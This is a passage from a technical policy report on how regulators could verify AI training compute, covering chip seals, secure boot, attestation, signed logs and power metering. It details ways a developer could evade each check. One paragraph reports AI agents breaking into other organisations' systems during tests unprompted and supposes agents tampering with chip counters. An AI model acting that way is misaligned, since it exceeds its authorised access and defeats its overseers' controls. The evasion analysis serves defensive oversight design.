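A rogue employee might tamper with chips to finish a project on time or earn a bonus. The employee wouldn't pay the company's fine, although the prospect of dismissal or prosecution may deter them. Making the company liable at least gives it a reason to supervise its staff, and tamper-evident chips would help it do so. An employee working alone could physically alter only a limited number of chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations. But an administrator who can send new firmware to every chip at once doesn't face this limit.

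Domestic inspectors have no general right to enter a subsidiary's data centre in another country, so a broken seal there may go unnoticed. The parent company may still fear penalties at home, and courts may be able to punish it for the subsidiary's conduct, depending on how the law is written. Ansari lists compute in other jurisdictions among the main gaps in domestic regulation. A regulator could require the parent to declare every chip in its corporate group and treat a refusal to allow inspections as a violation. This would work as long as the parent values its domestic business and the foreign government doesn't forbid the inspections.

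A cloud customer has no physical access to the chips it rents, so seals on the servers mainly guard against tampering by the provider. The customer can still attack the chips through software, lie about its work or spread a run across several providers. The provider may be more cautious than the customer, because it usually has little to gain from hiding one customer's training run and would put its whole business at risk. These incentives change if the provider owns a large stake in the customer or relies on it for much of its revenue.

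Fines have little effect on a company that is nearly insolvent, because it can't lose more than it has. Suppose the company in the example has only $80 million in assets. If it tampers and escapes detection, it gains $200 million. If inspectors catch it, it goes bankrupt and loses the $80 million, whether the fine is $500 million or $5 billion. At a detection probability of 50%, tampering is worth an average of $60 million to the company, and only a probability above 71% would deter it.

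Managers of a company that has no money might still fear personal fines or prison. If the chips needed a periodically renewed licence to operate, the regulator could also withhold it, as CNAS suggests for users who refuse a legally required check. This would punish the company, but the chips would need tamper resistance to stop the company from bypassing the licence.

A wealthy company with government backing may not fear penalties, because it might expect the government to pay its fines, drop the case or keep foreign inspectors out. Government laboratories could also help it tamper with the chips and remove the traces. Petrie and Aarne think a covert state operation could involve hundreds of specialists, far more than they expect from a company acting alone. These concerns apply to a company if its government would protect it after a violation, not merely because it has received public investment.

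An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on computers with some independence) could tamper with chips even if nobody at the company had decided to break the rule. In 2026, AI developers disclosed incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests without being told to. The incidents didn't involve chips' operation counters, but they show that an agent can break rules its developer would rather obey.

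The threat of a fine can't be expected to deter an AI agent as it deters a board of directors. It can still make a company more careful about which systems its agents can reach, if the company is legally responsible for what they do. Otherwise, the company could blame an agent for tampering that its managers had wanted. Seals don't reveal software attacks, so chips would need to reject unauthorised firmware, whether it came from an employee or an agent.

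## Secure boot and firmware measurement

Secure boot is a start-up process that runs only firmware signed with an approved key, which prevents unauthorised or altered firmware from running. A separate process, firmware measurement, records a cryptographic hash of each piece of firmware as the chip loads it. Measurement does not block firmware, but it lets an inspector find out afterwards which firmware the chip loaded.

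The deterrence argument relies mainly on the record of firmware measurements, but prevention also matters because a developer could repeat a firmware attack across all its chips.

### Starting up from the root of trust

To check its firmware, a chip needs code that does the checking and a key to check against. These make up its root of trust, the small part of the chip that all its other security claims depend on. Nothing inside the chip checks the root of trust, so the chip's users have to trust whoever designed and made it.

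The code that checks the firmware sits in read-only memory, which the manufacturer builds into the silicon and nobody can rewrite. The chip always runs this code first when it powers on. The manufacturer stores its public key in fuses, tiny elements that it can set once but never reset. Because fuses take up space, many chips store only a hash of the key. The firmware file then includes the full key, and the chip hashes that key and compares the result with the hash in the fuses.

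Start-up proceeds in four steps:

1. The code in read-only memory copies the first piece of firmware into the chip. Copying comes first because someone could otherwise swap the firmware between the check and the moment it runs.
2. The code hashes this firmware and uses the public key to check the manufacturer's signature.
3. If the signature matches, the firmware starts. If it doesn't, the chip stops.
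4. That piece of firmware checks the next one in the same way, and so on until the whole chip is running.

A developer could replace the memory component that stores the firmware, but the altered firmware would fail the second step, because the developer doesn't have the manufacturer's private key.

Nvidia's H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that most AI developers use. Several small processors manage the rest of the chip, and each needs its own firmware. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced together the start-up sequence in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, using driver code, patents and an Nvidia engineer's post on a developer forum. A security processor starts first, and its read-only code checks its firmware. On some boards, a separate chip also checks that firmware. The security processor then checks the first firmware for a second processor, which controls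 the GPU's resources. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the hardware also prevents changes to the firmware between loading and the next restart.

Signatures alone don't prevent someone from installing old firmware. Suppose version 7 has a flaw that lets a program pause the operation counter, and version 8 fixes it. The manufacturer's signature on version 7 is still valid, so a developer could reinstall it and exploit the flaw. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a version number in secure memory. As Petrie and Aarne describe it, the chip runs only firmware with a higher version number than the stored one, so once the stored number is 7, version 7 no longer starts.

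Rollback protection doesn't force anyone to install version 8. If a developer never updates its chips, the stored number stays low and version 7 keeps passing secure boot. A regulator would have to learn which version each chip is running.

If a developer bypasses the signature check, the altered firmware starts normally, and secure boot itself leaves no record of the failure.

### Folding hashes into a register

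A measurement register is a small piece of memory that software can't set to a value of its choice. It starts at a fixed value, usually zero, when the chip powers on. After that, software can only fold new values into it. Before each component runs, the code already in control hashes that component and updates the register:

new = H(old, H(component))

H is the hash function, and the comma means the chip joins the two values end to end before hashing them. Since a hash has a fixed length, one register can summarise any number of components.

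Suppose a chip loads three components: a boot loader, the firmware that counts operations and the firmware that manages memory. Their hashes are 412, 305 and 868, respectively. Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example replaces the formula with a toy rule: multiply the old register value by 7, add the component's hash and keep the last three digits. A developer then changes the counting firmware so that it skips every second operation, which changes its hash from 305 to 627.

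| Step | Register with the approved firmware | Register with the changed counter |
|---|---|---|
| Power on | 000 | 000 |
| Boot loader | 412 | 412 |
| Counting firmware | 189 | 511 |
| Memory firmware | 191 | 445 |

The inspector expects the register to end on 191 but finds 445. The final values differ even though the memory firmware is the same, because each value depends on the one before.

The boot loader measures the counting firmware before that firmware starts, so the altered version cannot prevent its own hash from being recorded. Once running, however, it can submit a false measurement of the third component. Under the toy rule, the altered firmware could conceal the change by submitting 614 instead of 868, which would bring the register back to 191, since 7 × 511 + 614 = 4,191. With a real hash function, finding such a value is infeasible.

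The code that takes the first measurement has to be in read-only memory. Otherwise, a developer could alter it to submit 412 as the measurement of any boot loader.

A final value of 445 shows that something has changed but not what, so chips can also keep a list of the individual hashes. The inspector can detect edits to the list by recalculating the final value from it and comparing the result with the register. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, warn that a single opaque value for a whole system becomes unmanageable when its owner updates components one at a time. For example, if each of three components has five approved versions, there are 125 acceptable final values.

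### Remote attestation

An inspector doesn't have to visit the data centre to see a chip's measurements. In remote attestation, the chip sends a signed report of its identity and measurements to a verifier, which may be the regulator or a service that the regulator trusts. The exchange has four steps:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip puts the nonce and its measurements into a report and signs it with a private key.
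3. The verifier checks the signature. It also checks a chain of certificates, which are signed statements about who owns a key, to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes of approved firmware.

Without the nonce, a developer could save a report on Monday, load altered firmware on Tuesday and send Monday's report whenever the regulator asked. A report containing Tuesday's nonce can't date from Monday, because nobody could have guessed the number in advance.

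Gu and colleagues found that the H100 has a chain of five certificates ending with Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked. The chip's report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component or setting. The verifier compares them with signed files of reference values that Nvidia publishes for each version of its driver and firmware.

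If every check succeeds, the verifier can conclude that a chip with a genuine key loaded approved firmware when it last started, and that the chip answered after the verifier sent the nonce. This assumes the key and the root of trust are sound.

A failed check is weaker evidence, because it can have many innocent causes. The reference list may not yet include a new driver, or a certificate may have expired. Intel (2026), which runs an attestation service that covers Nvidia's GPUs, warns that delays at Nvidia's own service can cause a nonce to expire before the check finishes. A regulator would have to allow repeat attempts, and could then send an inspector to the chips that kept failing.

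A developer might also cheat the check by forwarding the nonce from an altered chip to an unaltered one and returning the unaltered chip's answer. The sample reports in Intel's documentation include a unique number for each GPU, so a regulator with a register of declared chips could demand a valid answer from every chip on it. The developer would then need every declared chip to be running approved firmware at the time of the check.

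A developer could still restart its chips with approved firmware just before a scheduled check and switch back afterwards. Thomas and colleagues include such temporary repairs among an adversary's possible moves. Unannounced checks with short deadlines would make this harder, because restarting thousands of chips interrupts a training run.

### TPM, DICE and open designs

Ordinary computers have long used a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) to hold keys and measurement registers. TPMs began as separate chips, but manufacturers increasingly build them into the main processor. TPMs use the register formula above. But a server's TPM typically measures the server's own start-up software, which doesn't necessarily include the firmware inside attached AI chips.

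The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is a standard that builds measurement into the keys themselves. It comes from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM. Each chip has a secret of its own, which only the first code can read. That code combines the secret with a hash of the first piece of firmware:

secret 1 = H(device secret, H(firmware 1))

It then blocks access to the device secret and passes on only secret 1. The first piece of firmware combines secret 1 with the hash of the next piece to make secret 2, and so on. The chip derives its signing keys from these secrets, so altered firmware gets a different key. Either the manufacturer has never certified that key, or the key's certificate contains the unfamiliar hash.

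Nvidia uses a similar principle. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100 combines a secret from its fuses with firmware measurements to produce the key that signs its reports. *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on a confidential AI system, also describes the GPU deriving this key from measurements each time it starts.

Chip designers can use an existing open-source design for a root of trust. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia began together, is for data-centre chips. OpenTitan, which Google launched with several partners, is for security chips more generally. Ansari reports a recommendation to use such a design in the separate processor that would monitor an AI chip.

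Anyone can search an open design for flaws, but that doesn't show whether a particular chip matches the design. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the published design with physical scans of randomly selected chips.

### Features of current data-centre chips

Nvidia sells attestation as part of confidential computing, which protects a customer's data and models from the company that operates the servers. The customer's software checks the chips' attestation reports before sending the chips anything valuable. A regulator could use the same reports to check on the chips' owner.

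In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described Nvidia's version as an early release limited to a single server. Gu and colleagues tested only one GPU at a time, because confidential computing on their machine didn't support more. Nvidia has since extended confidential computing to larger systems. The table draws on Nertney and Mandakolathur's August 2025 white paper for Hopper and Blackwell, and on Nvidia's 2026 product page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, for Rubin.

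| Generation | Largest group of chips described | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (includes the H100) | Eight GPUs in one server | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell | Eight GPUs in one server | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin | A rack of 72 GPUs and 36 main processors | Inside one protected domain |

Nvidia says the eight-GPU mode on Hopper is already generally available. According to Intel's June 2026 documentation, a single request can attest up to eight Hopper or Blackwell GPUs. The reply contains one overall result and separate details for each GPU. At eight GPUs per request, checking all 100,000 of the hypothetical company's chips would take 12,500 requests, which software could send automatically.

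Hopper and Blackwell GPUs also depend on the server's main processor, which must have its own confidential-computing features. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which an Intel processor produces a report on the customer's virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the server) and the GPU produces a second report. The GPU releases the keys for encrypted communication only after the checks succeed. Intel also offers a report on the GPU alone but considers the combined check more secure.

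Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, announced a conference talk in June on attesting whole racks and groups of servers. They describe the difficulty of treating dozens of GPUs, processors and network switches as one trusted system. Unless something binds the components together, an attacker could substitute one or relay answers from elsewhere. Attestation works across many chips, but valid reports from individual chips don't prove that the chips belong to the system they appear to belong to.

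Nvidia also offers Fleet Intelligence, a service for checking a whole data centre. Converge Digest (2026) reported in May that it was available free to owners of Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. A program on each server sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud, and Nvidia uses its attestation service to verify the chips' integrity. The service's attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to a vendor's glossary entry, Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*. If that is right, a regulator would need another method for the many Hopper H100s still in use.

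Nvidia announced the monitoring software as optional, so a developer can decline to install it. A regulator would need a legal right to the results. The program runs on the developer's own servers, so the developer could withhold a report but couldn't forge the chip's signature.

The reports contain less than a regulator might want. Intel's sample report lists the chip's model and unique number, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging is off, the driver and firmware versions, and the results of the certificate and hash checks, but not the number of operations the chip has performed.

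A regulator also can't simply switch on the counters the chips already have. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia disables the performance counters in full confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing. These appear to be the counters Ansari would use for near-term domestic regulation. A development mode keeps the counters available while data stays encrypted. Nvidia could also write firmware that reads the counters inside the chip and signs only the totals, which would reveal less about the developer's work.

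Verification depends on Nvidia, which runs the services that check reports, supply reference values and confirm whether certificates are still valid. Intel can now check reports without sending them to Nvidia, but it still needs reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. If Nvidia mistakenly approved bad firmware, the verifier would approve it too.

### What a valid report can miss

A measurement shows only what a chip loaded. If approved firmware has a flaw, an attacker could take control of it while it is running, and the measurements will still match the reference values. For this reason, Thomas and colleagues criticise systems that record information only at start-up, especially if the machines run for a long time between restarts.

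Their solution is to measure the running software again. They tested it on a computer that filters email between two networks, using a tool that searches the core of the operating system for changes an intruder would need to make to stay in control. Attestation slowed the computer by only about 1.3%. The result is encouraging, but an AI chip runs very different firmware, and outsiders would probably need the manufacturer's help to build a similar tool for it. An intruder who left before the next measurement might also go undetected.

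Even genuine, uncompromised firmware may run a program the regulator would object to. Petrie and Aarne point out that confidential computing makes records of a workload harder to falsify but doesn't prevent the developer from running other software outside it. An account of what the chips did over a month requires signed logs as well as firmware measurements.

A stolen key undermines attestation more directly. Anyone who has copied a chip's private signing key can put the verifier's nonce and the approved hashes into a false report, sign it on an ordinary laptop and pass every check. The manufacturer can revoke the certificate only after someone discovers the theft.

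Stealing one chip's key doesn't necessarily help a developer much in misreporting a large training run. If the regulator expects a separate answer from each declared chip, misreporting 10,000 chips takes 10,000 keys. But if the manufacturer keeps copies of the chips' secrets, a single theft from its database could expose all of them.

Makers of confidential-computing hardware have generally left sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. Nvidia explicitly excludes them in its white paper but promises protection against basic physical attacks, such as a device that taps the connection between the GPU and the main processor. Gu and colleagues note that opening the chip's package to probe its connections is difficult and likely to permanently damage the silicon. Research published since 2025 has nevertheless shown that attackers with physical access to a server can defeat some confidential-computing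 protections.

A cloud customer may reasonably accept this limit, because a reputable provider has little reason to attack its own hardware. A regulator has more reason to worry, because the developer has a motive to attack the chips and unlimited time with them. Petrie and Aarne still think existing confidential computing may be secure enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. Their judgement is plausible for attacks that must be repeated on every chip, but it depends on physical protection of the keys, or at least on seals that show when someone has tried to reach them.

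### When the developer designs the chip

Secure boot and attestation are most useful when the chip's maker and the developer are different companies. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all design AI chips and develop models, so each may hold the key that authorises firmware for its own chips.

Suppose the hypothetical company had designed its 100,000 chips itself. It writes firmware that counts only every second operation and signs it with its own key, so secure boot accepts it. The chip measures the firmware correctly and gets a new hash, but the company also publishes the reference values, and it adds the new hash to the list. The verifier finds a genuine key, a fresh nonce and an approved hash. All the seals on the servers are intact, because nobody has opened anything. (Volkswagen's emissions software was likewise approved by the manufacturer.)

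Secure boot gives a regulator almost no protection against this company. Measurement still helps, because the altered firmware has a different hash from the unaltered version. A regulator that kept its own list of hashes would notice a new one and could ask what had changed. But manufacturers often update firmware to fix faults, so the company could easily claim that the new version was one of these fixes.

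The company may control the device keys too. If it kept a copy of each chip's secret during manufacturing, it could sign false reports without changing the firmware. Each chip could instead generate its own private key and never release it, but the company designed the circuit that generates the key.

Using Nvidia's chips avoids the most direct conflict of interest. For the developer to cheat, Nvidia would have to help, which would risk its reputation with its other customers. A regulator might still worry about a very large customer that could pressure Nvidia, or about an Nvidia employee with access to the signing keys.

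### Co-signing, source review and public registers

One remedy is to require a second signature. The chip's fuses would hold two public keys, one from the company and one from an outside body, and the chip would run only firmware that both had signed. Petrie and Aarne propose a more flexible version for their monitoring processor, which would accept an update only if enough designated parties had authorised it. If three of five parties had to agree, for example, one slow or uncooperative party couldn't block an urgent security fix, and the company couldn't approve a deceptive version alone.

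Existing chips would be hard to convert, because the manufacturer has already set their fuses. The manufacturer could issue first-stage firmware that required a second signature for everything after it. But if the manufacturer alone signed the first stage, it could later replace that version with one that didn't require the second signature. The verifier would have to use measurements to check that each chip still ran the stricter version.

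The outside body also needs to know what it is signing. Its reviewers would have to read the source code, the human-readable text that a compiler turns into the file that runs on the chip. They would then compile the code themselves and check that the result has the same hash as the company's file. This works only if the same source code always produces an identical file, which programmers call a reproducible build. Otherwise, the company could show reviewers harmless code and install a file built from different code.

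Gu and colleagues' study of the H100 shows how little outsiders can learn without such access. They read the memory range that controls the GPU four bytes at a time, which took more than four million reads. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields returned other values. Nvidia has published no specification that explains what all these fields do, and the researchers asked it to be more open about them. They also found conflicting public accounts of which internal processor produces the attestation report.

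Even with full access to the source code, an auditor could miss a deliberate flaw, because firmware is long and such a flaw can look like an ordinary mistake. Petrie and Aarne's separate monitoring processor would be easier to audit than a complete AI chip, and could have a public design without revealing the chip maker's trade secrets. They also suggest running the same checks on three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the result that at least two agree on. A single dishonest manufacturer could then cause a disagreement but couldn't decide the result.

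A public register of firmware would add lasting evidence. The company would enter the hash of every version in a public list that nobody could edit afterwards, and verifiers would accept only hashes on the list. Web browsers already use public logs of this kind to expose fraudulent website certificates. The company couldn't quietly approve a special version for a few thousand chips, because verifiers would reject that version unless its hash was on the list. The company could still enter deceptive firmware in the register.

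A hash alone doesn't let anyone reconstruct the firmware, so the company should also have to deposit the firmware file and its source code with an outside body. Investigators could then examine an old version years later, for instance after a tip from an employee. This would deter a compliance-minded developer, because the developer couldn't destroy the evidence or predict how good investigators' tools will become.

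These firmware checks would not detect deliberate flaws in the read-only code or the circuits. Scans of randomly selected chips might reveal such flaws, and a regulator could also take measurements from outside the chip, such as power readings. Petrie and Aarne note that these readings are difficult to falsify without physical changes and could be compared with other records.

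## Signed logs

Firmware measurements cover only what a chip loads, so an inspector also needs a log, a dated record of events, to learn what the chip did afterwards. The developer owns the servers and would normally store the log, so it could easily edit an ordinary file. In a signed log, the device signs its entries and links them so that later alterations can be detected.

### What a chip would record

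Under the hypothetical reporting rule, each of the company's 100,000 chips could write a log entry every hour. If a chip can't keep its own log, the server's main processor could keep one for it.

| Information in the entry | Use to an inspector |
|---|---|
| Chip's identity | Matches the entry to a declared chip |
| Firmware measurements | Show whether approved firmware wrote the entry |
| Running time | Shows whether the chip was busy when the developer says it was idle |
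| Links to other chips | Help distinguish one large run from many small ones |
| Summary of work done | Could include an operation count, a list of programs or a fingerprint of the model |
| Restarts | Explain gaps and show when the firmware could have changed |

At 200 bytes each, the log entries from all the chips would total about 175 GB a year, which would fit on a laptop.

### Linking and signing the entries

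A hash chain makes each entry depend on the ones before it. When the chip writes an entry, it hashes the entry together with the previous hash:

new hash = H(previous hash, new entry)

A measurement register works the same way. If someone changes an old entry, its hash and all later hashes no longer match.

The developer could recalculate all the later hashes, since anyone can run the hash function. The chip therefore signs each hash with its private key, and the developer can't produce valid signatures for the recalculated hashes.

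A signed log still looks valid if entries are missing from the end. To detect this, the chip can number its entries with a counter that only goes up. An inspector sends a nonce, the chip replies with a signed statement of its current count, and the inspector compares that count with the number on the last entry. The counter needs memory that keeps its value without power and that nobody can reset.

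The chip can also send its latest hash every day to an outside party, such as the regulator, an auditor or a public register. Each hash is only 32 bytes long but commits the developer to every log entry up to that point. The outside party keeps its copy even if the developer later steals the chip's key or destroys the chip.

### An altered entry and a deleted ending

Suppose one of the company's chips has a log with eight entries, one for each month from January to August. (A real log would have thousands.) Each entry gives the largest number of other chips that the chip was linked to that month. In April, all 100,000 chips worked on the unreported training run, and the developer later changes that month's figure from 99,999 to 7.

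The table uses the toy rule from the firmware example (multiply by 7, add the new hash, keep the last three digits).

| Entry | Other chips linked | Entry's own hash | Original chain | Chain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 214 | 214 | 214 |
| 2 | 7 | 530 | 028 | 028 |
| 3 | 63 | 877 | 073 | 073 |
| 4 | 99,999, changed to 7 | 361, changed to 725 | 872 | 236 |
| 5 | 63 | 902 | 006 | 554 |
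| 6 | 7 | 145 | 187 | 023 |
| 7 | 63 | 638 | 947 | 799 |
| 8 | 7 | 419 | 048 | 012 |

If the developer changes only the entry, the hash chain exposes the change, because the inspector calculates 236 for April and finds 872 in the file. If the developer also replaces the last five chain values, the chain is consistent again, but the chip's signatures don't match the new values. A developer that had stolen the signing key could replace the signatures too. The outside deposit would still expose the change, because the outside party received 048 in August and the altered log ends on 012.

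Now suppose the run took place in July and August, and the developer deletes the last two entries. The remaining six form an unbroken chain ending in 187, and their signatures are all valid. The chip's counter exposes the deletion because it reads 8. The outside deposit also exposes it, because it includes the values 947 and 048, which are missing from the shortened log.

The developer might instead restore the chip's memory to its state at the end of June and have the chip write and sign harmless entries for July and August. A counter that nobody can turn back prevents this, and the outside party would notice that it already held a different hash for July.

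If the developer deleted the last two entries, made no deposits after June and reported the chip destroyed, none of the safeguards would show what was missing. A regulator would therefore have to investigate missed deposits promptly. The deposit interval limits how much recent history a developer can lose without contradicting an outside record.

### Keys that change with every entry

Cryptographers have worked on logs for untrusted machines since the 1990s. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed a way to protect old entries even after an attacker takes over the machine. The machine shares a secret key with a trusted computer elsewhere. It uses this key to attach an authentication code to each entry, which nobody can calculate without the key. It then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one:

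key 5 = H(key 4)

An attacker who breaks in after entry 8 finds only key 9. Hash functions can't feasibly be reversed, so the attacker can't recover key 4 and forge a new code for the fourth entry. This property is called forward security. The trusted computer still has the first key and can calculate all the others from it to check the log.

Forward security helps against a company that completes a run in April and decides in September to cover it up. It doesn't help if the company took control of the chip in March, because the chip will then log whatever the company wants. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect entries written after the attacker gains control. A company that intends to hide a month-long training run could plan the tampering along with the run, so secure boot and physical seals still matter.

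Shared keys also weaken a log as evidence in court, because a regulator that holds the first key can check the codes but could also have forged them. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter point out that the public can't verify such logs, and that public-key schemes, which would allow it, take much more computation. For a chip that writes one entry an hour, the extra computation would hardly matter.

### Merkle trees

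A hash chain is inconvenient for checking single entries. To confirm that an entry belongs to the log, an inspector has to recalculate every hash from that entry up to the latest deposit.

A Merkle tree shortens this check by combining record hashes in pairs. In a four-record example from transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, the log hashes each record, hashes the first two results together and the last two together, then combines those two hashes into a top hash. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the developer supplies the record, the hash of record 4 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The inspector can then calculate the top hash and compare it with the deposited one.

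The proof needed two hashes for four records, and each doubling of the log adds one more hash. A log that starts with one record and doubles 20 times has 1,048,576 records, so 20 hashes are enough to prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million.

Crosby and Wallach built a log on this principle in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). In a log of 80 million events, their prototype needed 3 KB of data to prove that a given event was present, while a hash chain might need 800 MB. The prototype could also prove that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, which catches a developer that has rolled the log back and written a different history.

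The hypothetical company could put all its chips' entries into one tree and deposit a single hash for the whole company. A year of hourly entries would total 876 million, and proving that any one of them is in the tree would take 30 hashes, or less than 1 KB. The 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, just fast enough for 100,000 chips to each write an entry every minute.

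The savings depend on someone requesting the proofs. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log isn't tamper-evident if its keeper knows that nobody will audit a particular entry. Auditors also have to compare the top hashes they receive, since a company could otherwise show one history to the regulator and another to its insurer.

### Snapshots of the model's weights

Hours and links describe a run's size but not what the chips were training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed logging the model itself. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. At random moments, the firmware would briefly freeze the chip, copy those weights to the developer's storage and record their hash. The timing has to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in false weights just beforehand.

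The chip would either keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the inspector trusts. In the second version, the chip couldn't resume work until the server confirmed receipt. Approved firmware would have to do the logging, and attestation could verify that it does.

The inspector later asks the developer for the weights that match a hash and for a training transcript, which contains the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model that led to those weights. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the inspector would check the transcript in other ways, such as repeating short segments of the run. Shavit thinks it plausible that a developer couldn't find a fake transcript that looks legitimate and leads to exactly the same weights, but presents this as a problem for further research.

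Snapshots could be infrequent. Shavit's calculations assume that each chip takes one every ten days on average, which would give about 290,000 across the company's chips during its 29-day run. A snapshot taken before a run has crossed the threshold doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. Shavit therefore only promises to detect runs of at least twice the threshold, although a regulator could set the threshold lower to compensate.

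The scheme also has to exclude chips that do other work. Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish AI training from workloads such as climate modelling, so some chips would need exemptions, and a developer could try to train on the exempt chips.

Petrie and Aarne adopt random snapshots in a proposal they call transparent logging. The hardware would store the hashes, and auditors would examine the snapshots together with the code and data that explain the changes between them. The log could also include the programs each chip ran and its network traffic. The two authors warn that skilled engineers might need a lot of time to check that a developer hadn't designed a workload to hide a violation.

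A full list of operations would be much larger than hourly summaries. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chip might run ten small programs a second, each needing 1 KB to describe. Over 29 days, each chip would produce a manageable 25 GB, but all 100,000 chips would produce 2.5 million GB. Checks that trace a computation across the whole cluster would therefore have to be divided among many machines.

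### Prototypes and their overhead

These proposals go beyond what current chips offer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that even the H100 has no built-in sealed logging. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that on-chip weight logging is one to five years away.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a software prototype that keeps a signed hash chain of every training step. It records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after each step, along with hashes of the data, and repeats randomly chosen steps to check them. On a model with 2.02 billion weights, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. At that rate, the company's 29-day run would take up to five and a half days longer. Shavit's occasional snapshots might add much less overhead, but nobody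 can infer this from a test on a far smaller model.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a similar system, described in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, for cloud customers who want to check that a provider trained their model as agreed. The provider hashes intermediate results on the AI chips and gives the hashes to the customer, who can later have sampled portions of the training recalculated in protected hardware. The researchers tested the system on several open models and describe the overhead as modest.

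Both systems check only declared training runs, so a developer hiding a run would not start the logging software. *Training Witnesses* also relies in practice on a deliberately scrambled program that runs on the developer's own machine, and the developer must not be able to decipher or imitate it. A chip-based log would need to run automatically and keep its key in hardware.

### False entries and missing chips

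An intact log may still be false, just as a single signed record can be. Jin and colleagues match hashes to check that the stored records haven't changed, and separately repeat part of the computation to check that it was correct.

A log can also be true but incomplete. Even a perfect set of logs from the declared chips has no entries for undeclared ones.

A developer could also disguise one training run as two. It might train a model to just below the threshold, save the weights, restart the chips and reload the weights as ordinary data for a "new" run. Each run would have an accurate log, but neither would appear to cross the threshold. Petrie and Aarne suggest logging a hash of all data that enters the cluster. An auditor would then have to confirm where the data came from, or the hardware could accept only data whose hash was already several months old. The second option would slow the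 developer down without requiring anyone to read the data.

### Comparing logs with other records

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared work from ruling out undeclared work. It divides undeclared work into work in known data centres and work in hidden ones. Logs mainly help with declared work. An inspector has to compare the logs with records from other sources to find what the logs leave out.

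The simplest check is to compare the logs with a chip inventory. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips have a total of 72 million chip-hours, and the company should be able to account for each one as work, idle time or a fault. If half the chips' logs are missing, 36 million chip-hours will be unaccounted for. The inventory also needs checking against sales records and on-site inspections.

An inspector can also compare the logs with one another. If a chip records a link to a partner that has no log, the inspector knows to investigate that partner. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines periodically enter each other's latest hashes into their own logs, so that anyone rewriting one log would have to rewrite several. Neither method would reveal a group of undeclared chips connected only to each other.

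Network records offer evidence from outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. The developer would keep the original data, and an inspector could demand any part of it and check whether the developer's declared work accounts for it. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

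The device wouldn't stop a hidden training run but would make it hard to get the results out. It requires physical monitoring of the building, since the developer could otherwise add another cable or carry the model out on a drive. Cankaya and colleagues haven't built it yet, but they expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

### What power readings can exclude

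A power meter could reveal computation that the logs omit, because every operation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a developer could do without the total energy looking suspicious, assuming that the meter is perfect and that the declared work ran.

The amount is large because the energy used per operation varies. On Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers involved. A developer could choose numbers that need little energy for its declared work, let the inspector allow for numbers that need more, and use the difference for hidden work. Simple 8-bit operations used as little as 0.51 picojoules, so each declared operation could free enough energy for about two hidden 8-bit ones.

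The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues express the limit as a fraction of the operations the chip could perform in the declared format over the whole period. Each row of the table adds an assumption to those above it.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Hidden work the meter can't exclude |
|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
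| Energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it under known conditions | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two measured AI workloads | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its background power varied less | 0.059 |

The first figure exceeds 1 because the A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, as frontier training very likely would, the limit falls from 1.16 to 0.66. A real developer may not reach these upper limits, but in an experiment the researchers hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity while matching the energy use of an honest run.

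The lower figures depend on conditions that inspectors can't yet ensure. To measure how much energy declared work uses, they need to know the chip's clock speed, and no method of observing it independently is ready for use. Without such a method, repeating the work leaves the limit at about 1.

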